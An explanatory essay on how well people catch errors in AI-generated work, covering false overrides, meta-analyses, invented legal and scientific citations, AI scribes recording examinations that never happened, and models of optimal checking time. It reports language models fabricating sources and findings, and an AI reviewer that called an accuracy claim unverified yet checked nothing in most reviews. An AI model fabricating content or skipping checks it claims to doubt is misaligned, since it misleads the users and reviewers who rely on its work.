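Participants resisted the AI most when it accused someone of lying. When the better AI called a statement a lie, they moved its rating an average of 17 points out of 100 towards "true", compared with only 3 points towards "lie" when it called a statement true. They also departed further from accusations that the AI made confidently. This may be partly because anyone who is unsure and answers near the middle of the scale ends up furthest from an extreme verdict. But their departures did not grow with the AI's confidence when it called a statement true, so participants probably did dislike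 accusing people. That may also be reasonable, since someone who thinks a false accusation is worse than a missed lie should demand more evidence before endorsing an accusation.

The same loss appears across many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, nearly all of which left the final decision to the person. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, so that 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The second average conceals two opposite results:

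- When the AI was better alone, adding a person made things worse (−0.54).
- When the person was better alone, the combination beat both (+0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same set-up for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people working alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. On bird identification, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

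Most of those experiments used AI from before the current generation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI. In 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (−0.35). Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work. In both analyses, comparing the combination with the better of the two is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation where the AI was better.

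### What false override rates to put in the formula

Few of these researchers report f. But the share of answers still wrong after review is e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·f, so the accuracy before and after review puts limits on f. For the hotel reviews, e is 27% and accuracy after review is 69%. If people caught none of the AI's errors, they must have wrongly overruled 5% of its correct answers. If they caught all of them, they must have wrongly overruled 42%. The limits are narrower when the AI errs less, because f then depends less on c. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, where the AI was right 90% of the time and participants 81%, f was between 10% and 21%. The mammography experiment gives f directly, since radiologists chose the wrong rating for 18–20% of the images on which the AI's suggestion was right.

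| Task | AI answers that were right | False override rate (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | 70% | 18–20% |
| Classifying heart sounds, first block | 90% | 10–21% |
| Recommending release before trial | About 86% | About 12%, if judges chose at random |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 5–42% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 0–14% |

These studies all involved judgements that reviewers couldn't check against a source, and the AI was wrong at least a tenth of the time, which gave reviewers some reason to distrust it. Some of the radiologists' changes may also have been harmless shifts to a neighbouring category. A lawyer who must cite a statute before changing a deadline should have a much lower f.

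If the lawyers in the memo example spoiled 10% of correct memos instead of 2%, the break-even error rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. If each spoiled memo also cost $20,000 instead of $1,000, the break-even rate would be about 13%. At that higher cost, if the lawyers spoiled 20% of correct memos, it would be about 23%, roughly the error rate of the best AI on the legal tasks in APEX-Agents.

### What an organisation must record

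To separate false overrides from corrections and estimate f, a firm needs to keep:

- the AI's output as it stood before review, next to the version that went out
- the reviewer's reason for each change of substance, and whether the AI had the fact behind it
- a later verdict on which version was right, from the outcome or from an expert who doesn't know which version is the AI's
- the same verdict on a random sample of the outputs that the reviewer left alone

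Calculating f requires checking a sample of the unchanged outputs, because f is a share of the AI's correct outputs and reviewers accept some wrong ones. Suppose lawyers make changes of substance to 60 of 1,000 memos, and experts find that 42 of the changes fixed an error and 18 introduced one. The experts then check a random sample of the other 940 memos and estimate that 38 are wrong. By that estimate, the AI produced 920 correct memos and the lawyers spoiled 18 of them, so f is about 2%. The same audit puts e at 8%, since the AI got the other 80 memos wrong, and c at about 53%, since the lawyers fixed 42 of those 80.

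A precise estimate of f is harder to get. Even if the experts make no mistakes, 18 spoiled memos out of 920 are consistent with an f anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Review can improve the accuracy of an AI that errs once in 1,000 outputs only if f is below 0.1%. To be 95% confident of that, a firm would have to examine about 3,000 correct outputs and find none spoiled. Judging individual reviewers takes even more data. Angelova and colleagues found most of their estimates for individual bail judges too imprecise to rely on, even though the judges decided about 600 cases each on average.

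Some overrides also prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. A bank that refuses a loan its scoring model would have approved never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random share of the loans its officers want to refuse and accept some extra defaults. If it assigns applications to officers at random, it could instead compare strict officers with lenient ones, as in the bail research on judges.

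Reviewers might do better if they saw these results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. With that feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though either figure could be due to chance. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). None of the papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. A firm that already scores its overrides could test whether feedback helps by sending the results to half of its reviewers.

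## Whether professionals notice invented citations and findings

In most of the experiments so far, the AI's wrong answers were ones a colleague might have given, such as a mistaken diagnosis. Language models also fabricate content, such as a court decision that no court issued or an examination that no doctor performed. The evidence suggests that people who only read the text miss most of these fabrications, even though a competent professional would hardly ever produce them. Many reviewers don't look up the sources, which would expose nearly every invented citation.

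### Why polished writing misleads reviewers

Reviewers rarely check every line of a colleague's memo. An experienced lawyer looks for signs of care, such as clear prose, correctly formatted citations and specific details. These signs are useful when a colleague wrote the memo. Someone who gives a decision's name, court, year and page number has probably looked at the decision, since that is the usual way to get those details and inventing them could end a career.

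An AI can produce a full citation whether or not the decision exists. Suppose that 10% of a junior lawyer's memos are wrong, and that full citations appear in 95% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones. A partner who sees full citations can lower their estimate of the chance that the memo is wrong from 10% to about 3%. If an AI also gets 10% of its memos wrong but puts full citations in all of them, the estimate should stay at 10%. A partner who reads the AI's memo as if the junior had written it will underestimate the chance of an error by a factor of about three.

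*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the problem to how developers train language models. The models learn to predict the next piece of text from patterns in existing text, which favours fluent, plausible writing over accuracy. Further training on people's ratings can make this worse if it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed answers.

Invented references often contain the details that would reassure an expert. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. The real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. A referee who knew the field would recognise every name in one invented reference from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education.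 The reference has a real title, the right conference and a list of prominent scholars, none of whom wrote the paper.

Machine errors seem easier to catch when they make a sentence read oddly, as misheard words often do. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the reviewers added no errors, they caught about 88%. Odd wording shows reviewers where to look, though these reviewers may also have had the recording to check against.

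### Five kinds of error and what exposes them

Errors in AI-drafted text differ in what a reviewer has to do to find them:

- **A source that does not exist.** The reviewer looks it up.
- **A false quotation from a real source.** The reviewer opens the source and searches for the words.
- **A real source misdescribed.** The reviewer reads the relevant part and decides whether it supports the claim.
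- **An omission.** The reviewer repeats the research, or compares the draft with a list of what it should contain.
- **A finding absent from the scan or record.** The reviewer goes back to the original.

For each kind, the catch rate is a product of two shares:

c = (share of the errors on which the reviewer does the right check) × (share of those checks that lead to a correction)

When a memo cites a nonexistent decision, looking it up will nearly always expose the error, so c is close to the share of citations that lawyers look up. A lawyer who looks up one citation in five, chosen at random, will catch about 20% of the invented ones, however well they know the law. Legal skill also matters when a memo misdescribes a real decision, because a lawyer can open the decision and still misread it.

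### Sources that do not exist

Scientific references are the best place to measure how often reviewers catch invented material, because large databases list most published papers. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing in those databases, then subtracted the share from before language models came into use, which reflects ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases. They estimate that by August 2025 AI had invented about 0.2% to 0.4% of new references in three of their four collections and 1.9% in the fourth, SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. They put the total number of invented references for 2025 at 146,932.

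To see what review removes, the study followed 2,241 preprints on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers, through to journal publication. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there in the published versions. That implies that editors, referees and the authors themselves caught about 15% of them before publication.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The sample leaves out any papers that journals rejected, perhaps partly because of bad references, and authors may have cut some of the missing references to save space, without noticing that they were false. Referees don't usually see it as their job to look up every reference, so the 15% mostly reflects how few people check references rather than how well checking works.

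Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern at arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, where moderators screen each submission but don't audit reference lists. An estimated 78.8% of invented references got through. Moderators blocked the other 21% by rejecting whole manuscripts, which suggests that papers with invented references often have other faults that are easier to see.

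Counts from conferences confirm that expert reviewers miss such references, although they don't give a catch rate:

- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. That is about 1% of the papers it scanned, and three to five experts had reviewed each one.
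- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent conference.
- At the main American conference on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

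Familiarity with the literature may help researchers notice invented citations. In Zhao and colleagues' data, papers with invented references had senior authors who had published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers, depending on the collection. But less experienced researchers may also use AI more, and the audit can't separate that from a failure to notice.

### Invented authorities in court

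The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since kept a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

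Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 entries in October. A provisional count in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of the entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or law-firm teams. The other 18% are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that the list includes suspected and disputed incidents, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved improperly. He also warns that the percentages can't show which group makes more mistakes.

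Neither list can give the AI error rate, e, or the catch rate, c, because both lists count only errors that escaped review. Estimating e requires knowing how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and how many of those drafts contained an invention, and estimating c requires knowing how many inventions lawyers removed before filing. A list of 800 bad filings could be what remains after lawyers caught 99% of 80,000 bad drafts, or 20% of 1,000. The lists also miss inventions that nobody in court noticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes its scope as legal decisions rather than all fake citations.

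For the same reason, the recent fall in cases is hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, which would mean that e has fallen. But the count would also have fallen if lawyers had started looking up more citations, which would raise c. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, while Lee still considers the problem significant and had expected the technology to solve it by now.

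### Real sources, false contents

Confirming that a source exists doesn't show whether it supports the claim it is cited for. In *An v. Archblock* (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a motion that attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a real decision. The judge opened the decision, which concerned an arrest warrant for contempt, and could not find the sentence there or in any other case. The motion also relied on a real decision about a different procedural question, which did not make the point it was cited for.

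A later case in the same court, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), shows that an error can survive even after someone has pointed it out. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on 22 January 2026 after revising it with an AI tool. Five days later the other side reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the false descriptions. It still cited one real decision for the idea that company fiduciaries almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the company's. The judge found no such idea in that decision, which is about spending corporate funds for personal benefit.

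Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Anyone with the text of the decision can catch a false quotation in seconds by searching for the words, but to check a paraphrase, a reviewer has to read the decision and judge whether its meaning is close enough.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. In November the court fined the lawyer $2,500 and did not hold the firm responsible. Knowing about invented citations is evidently not enough to make a busy lawyer open the cases. The opposing lawyers, who had a strong reason to open them, found the errors within days.

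### Omissions in AI-drafted messages

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers had planted serious errors in four of the replies: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug.

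Of 20 doctors, 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with each of four errors in AI-drafted patient messages, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The catch rate was therefore 25% to 35%. For each error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the draft unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

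Doctors can catch some of the four errors by looking up a drug's spelling or the current vaccine advice, but they need clinical judgement to see that a child's symptoms need urgent care. The doctors missed all four errors about equally often. This suggests that they mostly just read the drafts, because looking things up should have helped them catch more of the errors that a lookup exposes. However, with 20 doctors and one or two errors of each type, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The patients were also fictitious, so the doctors may have taken less care than they would at work.

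Records from real use suggest that clinicians are less likely to use AI drafts with obvious faults, but that subtle faults don't deter them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in AI-drafted replies. Drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for drafts generally or those left unused. But a larger share of the errors in the used drafts were subtle failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling the patient when to seek urgent help. Clinicians may have passed over the worse drafts because of their style or because they had no time to edit them, so the difference doesn't measure how often they caught errors.

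Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page makes the reader suspicious. To find one, a doctor has to set the draft aside and ask what a good reply would contain. AI checkers have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models checking clinical notes were good at testing what a note contained but poor at noticing what it left out. They did much better when asked separate questions about individual facts, such as whether the note recorded a particular allergy, instead of one open question. The same approach might help people. For example, a lawyer could check whether each deadline memo considers events that pause the clock, rather than asking whether anything is missing.

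### Findings that are not in the record

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, including recordings with actor patients and scripts the researchers wrote. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. An error counted only if two further checks by AI models from different companies upheld it, with a third model settling disagreements. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one significant error.

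Two of the three scribes invented physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. A doctor reading the note later would assume a colleague had seen the rash.

These figures estimate e, since no clinician corrected the notes. They also depend heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues varied the checking models and their instructions, the share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Reviewers will nearly always agree on whether a court decision exists, but they will often disagree on whether a note is a fair account of a conversation, so what one reviewer considers a correction, another may consider a false override.

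Checking against the original works well when the original is text and someone has already picked out the suspect passage. Two clinicians who had the transcripts confirmed 32 of the 33 errors that Fox and colleagues asked them about. A doctor who signs a note at the end of a clinic usually has only their memory of the conversation to check it against. They should easily recognise an invented examination an hour later, but may not recognise a wrong dose.

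The little evidence on what doctors do in practice is mixed. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey in which 41% of British GPs who used AI scribes said they corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. About half thought the errors were minor, and if they are right, L would be small. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that 31 physicians in a pilot left 14.9% of the notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. Neither figure shows how many errors the physicians caught, because a doctor can correct the style of a note and overlook an invented finding.

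Checking an AI's finding against the original takes judgement when the original is an image. In the brain-scan experiment by Kim and colleagues, inexperienced readers failed to catch most of the AI's false findings even with the scan in front of them.

Doctors also record things that did not happen. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor in which raters found unsupported content in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. The raters may have been strict, but a doctor who reviews AI notes can't assume that every invented finding will look strange.

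### Whether such errors suit human reviewers

One view is that human review can help most with fabricated content. Error overlap should be very low, because a lawyer who researched the question would never come up with a nonexistent decision. If c depended only on what reviewers would get right on their own, it would be close to 100% for invented cases and lower for an ambiguous contract clause, which the lawyer and the AI might misread in the same way.

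The opposing view is that reviewers are especially likely to miss invented citations and findings, because their experience with colleagues has taught them to look for signs that these errors don't show. A lawyer who is used to spotting weak arguments in junior lawyers' work can mistake an invented decision for a real one they haven't come across before.

The two views are about different parts of the catch rate. Low overlap means that a reviewer who does the right check will usually recognise the error, but because of misleading signs, the reviewer often won't do that check. The table shows the result for each kind of error, as far as the evidence allows.

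| Error | Catch rate when people mostly read the text | Catch rate with the right check |
|---|---|---|
| Source that does not exist | About 15%, from preprint to journal | Nearly 100%, if the database is complete |
| False quotation | No good estimate | Nearly 100%, if the full text is available |
| Real source misdescribed | No good estimate | Depends on the reader's skill and care |
| Omission | 25–35%, in AI-drafted messages to patients | Depends on knowing what should be there |
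| Finding absent from a scan | Not applicable | 23% to 63% in the brain-scan experiment, by experience |
| Finding absent from a conversation | No good estimate | Probably high, with a transcript |

Reviewers could catch almost every error that can be checked by looking something up, but catch rates are low in practice because they don't look. A firm can fix that by requiring a record of each lookup, although this adds to the review cost, k. Requiring a check helps less when it depends on judgement, because reviewers who do it still miss errors.

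Another AI can catch many of the same inventions, which further weakens the claim that people have a special advantage over AI here. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested 69,557 references from ten models and found that different models seldom invented the same one. Requiring at least three models to agree on a reference raised the share that were accurate from 16.5% to 95.6%. A program given only the text of each reference could also rate a randomly chosen real reference as more likely to be real than an invented one about 88% of the time. One clue was that the invented references listed fewer authors.

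### What is left when software does the lookups

Software can now look up every citation in a document. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. As Hicks explains, the service checks only that a case exists, so a person still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point.

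The software's flags also need checking. The audit of computing education papers flagged 464 references as suspect, and the researchers confirmed only 30 as invented after checking them by hand. Their standard was conservative, so some of the other 434 may also have been false, but many were probably genuine sources that the software failed to match. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, the initial database search failed to match 4.9% of references. Extracting titles more accurately and removing sources that were not academic papers cut that to 1.54%. An author who deleted every flagged reference would make many false overrides by removing genuine sources.

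Automatic lookups can also miss false references. A search by title alone would accept a reference with a real title and the wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that apparently don't exist and are listed only because other papers cite them. A reviewer or program that treats any search result as proof that a work exists will accept these too.

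Software can partly automate some checks beyond whether a source exists. Commercial services called citators tell lawyers whether a later court has overturned a decision. For medical notes, Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. Omissions and errors of strategy are harder to catch. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. No database lists the arguments a brief should have made, so catching these errors takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

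As software takes over the lookups, the errors that reach the reviewer become fewer and harder to catch. To see how this affects the value of review, suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 memos wrong. Twenty cite a decision that doesn't exist, and 30 misdescribe a real one. As in the memo example, each uncaught error costs $20,000, each review costs $150, and review spoils 2% of correct memos at a cost of $1,000 each.

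Assume that lawyers who only read the memo catch 15% of the nonexistent decisions, the same rate as in the journals, and 40% of the misdescriptions. Looking up every citation raises the share of nonexistent decisions caught to 90%, and opening every cited decision raises the share of misdescriptions caught to 70%. The software finds all 20 nonexistent decisions, and the firm replaces them before the lawyer sees the memo. All of these rates except the 15% are hypothetical. For simplicity, every kind of review takes half an hour.

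| How the firm checks 1,000 memos | Errors the lawyers catch | Errors that escape | Net value per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers only read | 15 | 35 | $131 |
| Lawyers read and look up every citation | 30 | 20 | $431 |
| Software looks up citations, lawyers only read | 12 | 18 | $71 |
| Software looks up citations, lawyers open every decision | 21 | 9 | $251 |

If the lawyers previously only read each memo, the software cuts escaped errors from 35 to 18 per 1,000 memos, which saves the firm $340 per memo before the cost of the software. The lawyers' review is then worth less, because the software has removed some errors they would have caught. If the lawyers previously looked up every citation, the software prevents only two more errors per 1,000 memos, and its main benefit is the time it saves them.

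Whether the lawyers use that time to open the decisions matters more as the AI improves. With the software in place, the break-even error rate is about 2.1% if they only read the memo and 1.2% if they also open the decisions. If misdescriptions fell to 20 in 1,000 memos, a review would lose the firm about $10 if the lawyer only read the memo, but would still gain it $110 if the lawyer opened the decisions, enough to pay for another 22 minutes of reading.

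## How checking effort changes when AI errors become rare

As the AI improves, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of its errors even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Careful checking is less useful when there are fewer errors to find, people tend to miss things more often when they are rare, and a bonus for accurate work gives reviewers little reason to check carefully when nearly all the work is accurate anyway. All of these lower the catch rate, c, even if the remaining errors are no harder to see.

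### How long it makes sense to look

The net value formula treats a review as a fixed package, in which the lawyer spends k and catches a share c of the errors. In practice lawyers choose how long to look. Lijo models that choice with a search formula that B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. Measure every cost in minutes, so that k is simply the time spent checking, and let t be the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Then

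c = 1 − exp(−k/t)

If t is 5 minutes, the lawyer catches 63% of errors in the first 5 minutes of checking. Another 5 minutes raise the share caught, c, to 86%, and 5 more raise it to 95%. Each minute adds less than the one before because fewer errors are left to find.

The chance that a memo contains an error the lawyer would not yet have found is e·(1 − c). An extra minute finds such an error with a probability of about 1/t and saves L when it does. The lawyer should therefore stop when the extra minute saves exactly one minute:

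e·(1 − c)·L / t = 1

Solving for the checking time gives k = t·ln(e·L/t), where ln is the natural logarithm. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and the loss from an escaped error is 600 minutes, so L is 600 − 10 = 590. The table applies the formula to those numbers.

| AI error rate (e) | Best checking time | Catch rate (c) | Escaped errors per 1,000 memos | Net value per review |
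|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 | 41.7 minutes |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 | 15.6 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 | 0.1 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 | None |

As the error rate e falls from 10% to 1%, the catch rate c falls from 92% to 15%, even though the lawyer is just as good at finding errors. The lawyer is spending the best amount of time on checking, but a manager who tracked only the catch rate might suspect laziness.

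Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate e, so each tenfold drop in e saves the same 11.5 minutes, as long as checking remains worthwhile. If an escaped error were harmful enough to justify checking even at 99.9% accuracy, going from 99% to 99.9% would save a reviewer as much time as going from 90% to 99%.

### Why a better AI may let through just as many errors

In the fourth column, the share of memos that go out wrong stays at about 0.85% until e falls below that level. This is because the lawyer stops checking when e·(1 − c), the share of memos that go out with an uncaught error, reaches t/L, or 5/590. With a better AI, the lawyer reaches that point sooner and spends the saved time on something else. Quality improves only once e is below 0.85%, where checking is no longer worthwhile and every error goes uncaught.

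In this model, making errors easier to find improves quality more than making them rarer. If better links to the sources halved t to 2.5 minutes, the share of memos that go out with an error would also halve, to 0.42%. At an error rate of 1%, the lawyer would then check each memo for about 2.1 minutes instead of 0.8, because checking would catch more errors per minute.

Whether the share of wrong memos stays constant depends on the search formula. Lijo tried two other curves for how the chance of finding an error grows with time, and with both the share changed as the AI improved. It also changes if the lawyer stops at the first error found instead of checking for a set time. In that case, 0.60% of memos go out wrong when e is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so the share rises slightly as the AI improves.

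The result is different when a search can be finished. Suppose a memo has 20 citations, each takes a minute to look up, and an error is equally likely to be in any of them. Each lookup is then worth as much as the last, so the lawyer should do all 20 or none, as in Deming's rule. Doing all 20 is worthwhile if e is above 20/590, or 3.4%. At an error rate of 4%, the lawyer checks every citation and catches every error. If the AI improves to 3%, the lawyer stops checking and 3% of memos go out with an error. The combined loss from checking and errors still falls slightly, from about 20 minutes per memo to 18, but clients receive worse work. Lijo's AI reviewers were in a similar position, and they missed nothing at the error rates where they looked up every figure.

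### The threshold and the break-even rate

Every fixed-length review in this example breaks even at an error rate above the 0.85% threshold. If a firm set its review length when e was 10%, its lawyers would spend 12.3 minutes on every memo, and that review breaks even at an error rate of 2.3%. A 5-minute review breaks even at 1.3% and a 1-minute review at 0.9%. Shorter reviews have break-even rates closer to 0.85%, where even the first moments of checking are no longer worth it.

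At an error rate of 1.5%, the fixed review loses about 4 minutes per memo, while a check of just under 3 minutes gains about 1. But the model leaves out false overrides, in which lawyers spoil correct memos. If these happen as often in a quick check as in a long one, very short checks may do more harm than good, and the true threshold is higher.

### What happens when reviewers misjudge the AI

A lawyer needs to know the error rate, e, to follow the stopping rule. If e is 10% but the lawyer believes it is 1%, the lawyer checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of memos go out wrong instead of 0.85%. Timing the work would show a saving of about 12 minutes per memo, but after counting the extra errors, the firm loses 33.5 minutes per memo. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Failing to notice that the AI has improved is therefore a much smaller problem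 than believing an inflated claim about its accuracy.

Lijo tested the effect of an inflated accuracy claim on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the AI reviewer whose lookups followed Deming's rule. In the test, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true figure, the reviewer checked every draft and let no errors through. When they said 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It still corrected an error whenever it looked up a line that exposed one, so the false claim made it check less but did not impair its ability to recognise mistakes. In a third version, the instructions also told it to treat the claim as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the claim unverified and then checked nothing.

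People might respond differently, especially after a costly mistake. But *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

### Small differences in checking ability

Two lawyers who differ only in how quickly they find errors may treat the same AI differently. If e is 1.5%, a lawyer who needs 5 minutes to find an error should check for about 3 minutes, and will catch 44% of errors. A lawyer who needs 10 minutes shouldn't check at all, because e is below that lawyer's threshold of 1.7%.

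In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), workers can also refuse the AI's help and do the task by hand. If they delegate it, they can check the result or accept it unchecked. The gain or loss from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so a worker who gains from delegating one task gains most by delegating all of them. A slight difference in ability can therefore determine whether a worker delegates every task or none.

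In the main numerical example, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and people get 75% right. The formulas imply that a fairly efficient worker just below a certain level of checking ability does every task by hand, while one just above it delegates every task and detects about 35% of the AI's errors.

Workers who find the task more laborious delegate it regardless of how well they can check the AI's work. Their checking effort is zero below a certain level of ability and rises gradually from zero above it. That level is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, e. If the error rate halves, a worker has to be twice as good at checking before any checking is worthwhile, so more people delegate without checking as the AI improves. Huang and colleagues assume no bias or carelessness, and the workers who stop checking are acting in their own interest.

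### Searching for something rare

When errors are rare, people may also miss more of them without meaning to. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures resembling X-rays of luggage for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI work behaved the same way, the share of errors they catch, c, would fall from 93% to 70% just because errors had become rarer. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people stop searching sooner after a long run of pictures without a tool.

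In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the test with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among up to 18 blurred objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
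| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

When people could correct themselves, the differences between the miss rates could have been due to chance. Many of the original misses were apparently slips, in which someone saw the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". The average answer took less than three seconds. A lawyer who notices a wrong date in a memo is unlikely to approve it by reflex, so this part of the effect probably matters little for reviewing documents.

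False alarms also become rarer as the tools do, as the last column shows. In 1,000 displays with 20 tools, people who could not correct themselves made about 7 mistakes, nearly all of them misses. If they had kept the miss and false alarm rates from the 50% condition, they would have made about 9, mostly false alarms. Becoming less ready to report a tool therefore reduced the total number of mistakes. This is an improvement if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, but it is dangerous in airport screening, where a miss can let a weapon onto a plane.

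Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in conditions where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than when cancer was common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for miss rates of up to 30%.

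A radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so hasty key presses can't easily explain that result. The difference may be partly due to the artificial setting of the later session, where calling a healthy patient back had no consequences. Other medical studies have found no effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study in which disease frequency did not significantly affect accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because its images were fairly easy.

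The rarity of each kind of target may matter, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to see or less familiar. Still, a lawyer who often corrects wrong dates might easily miss the one memo in a thousand that names the wrong client.

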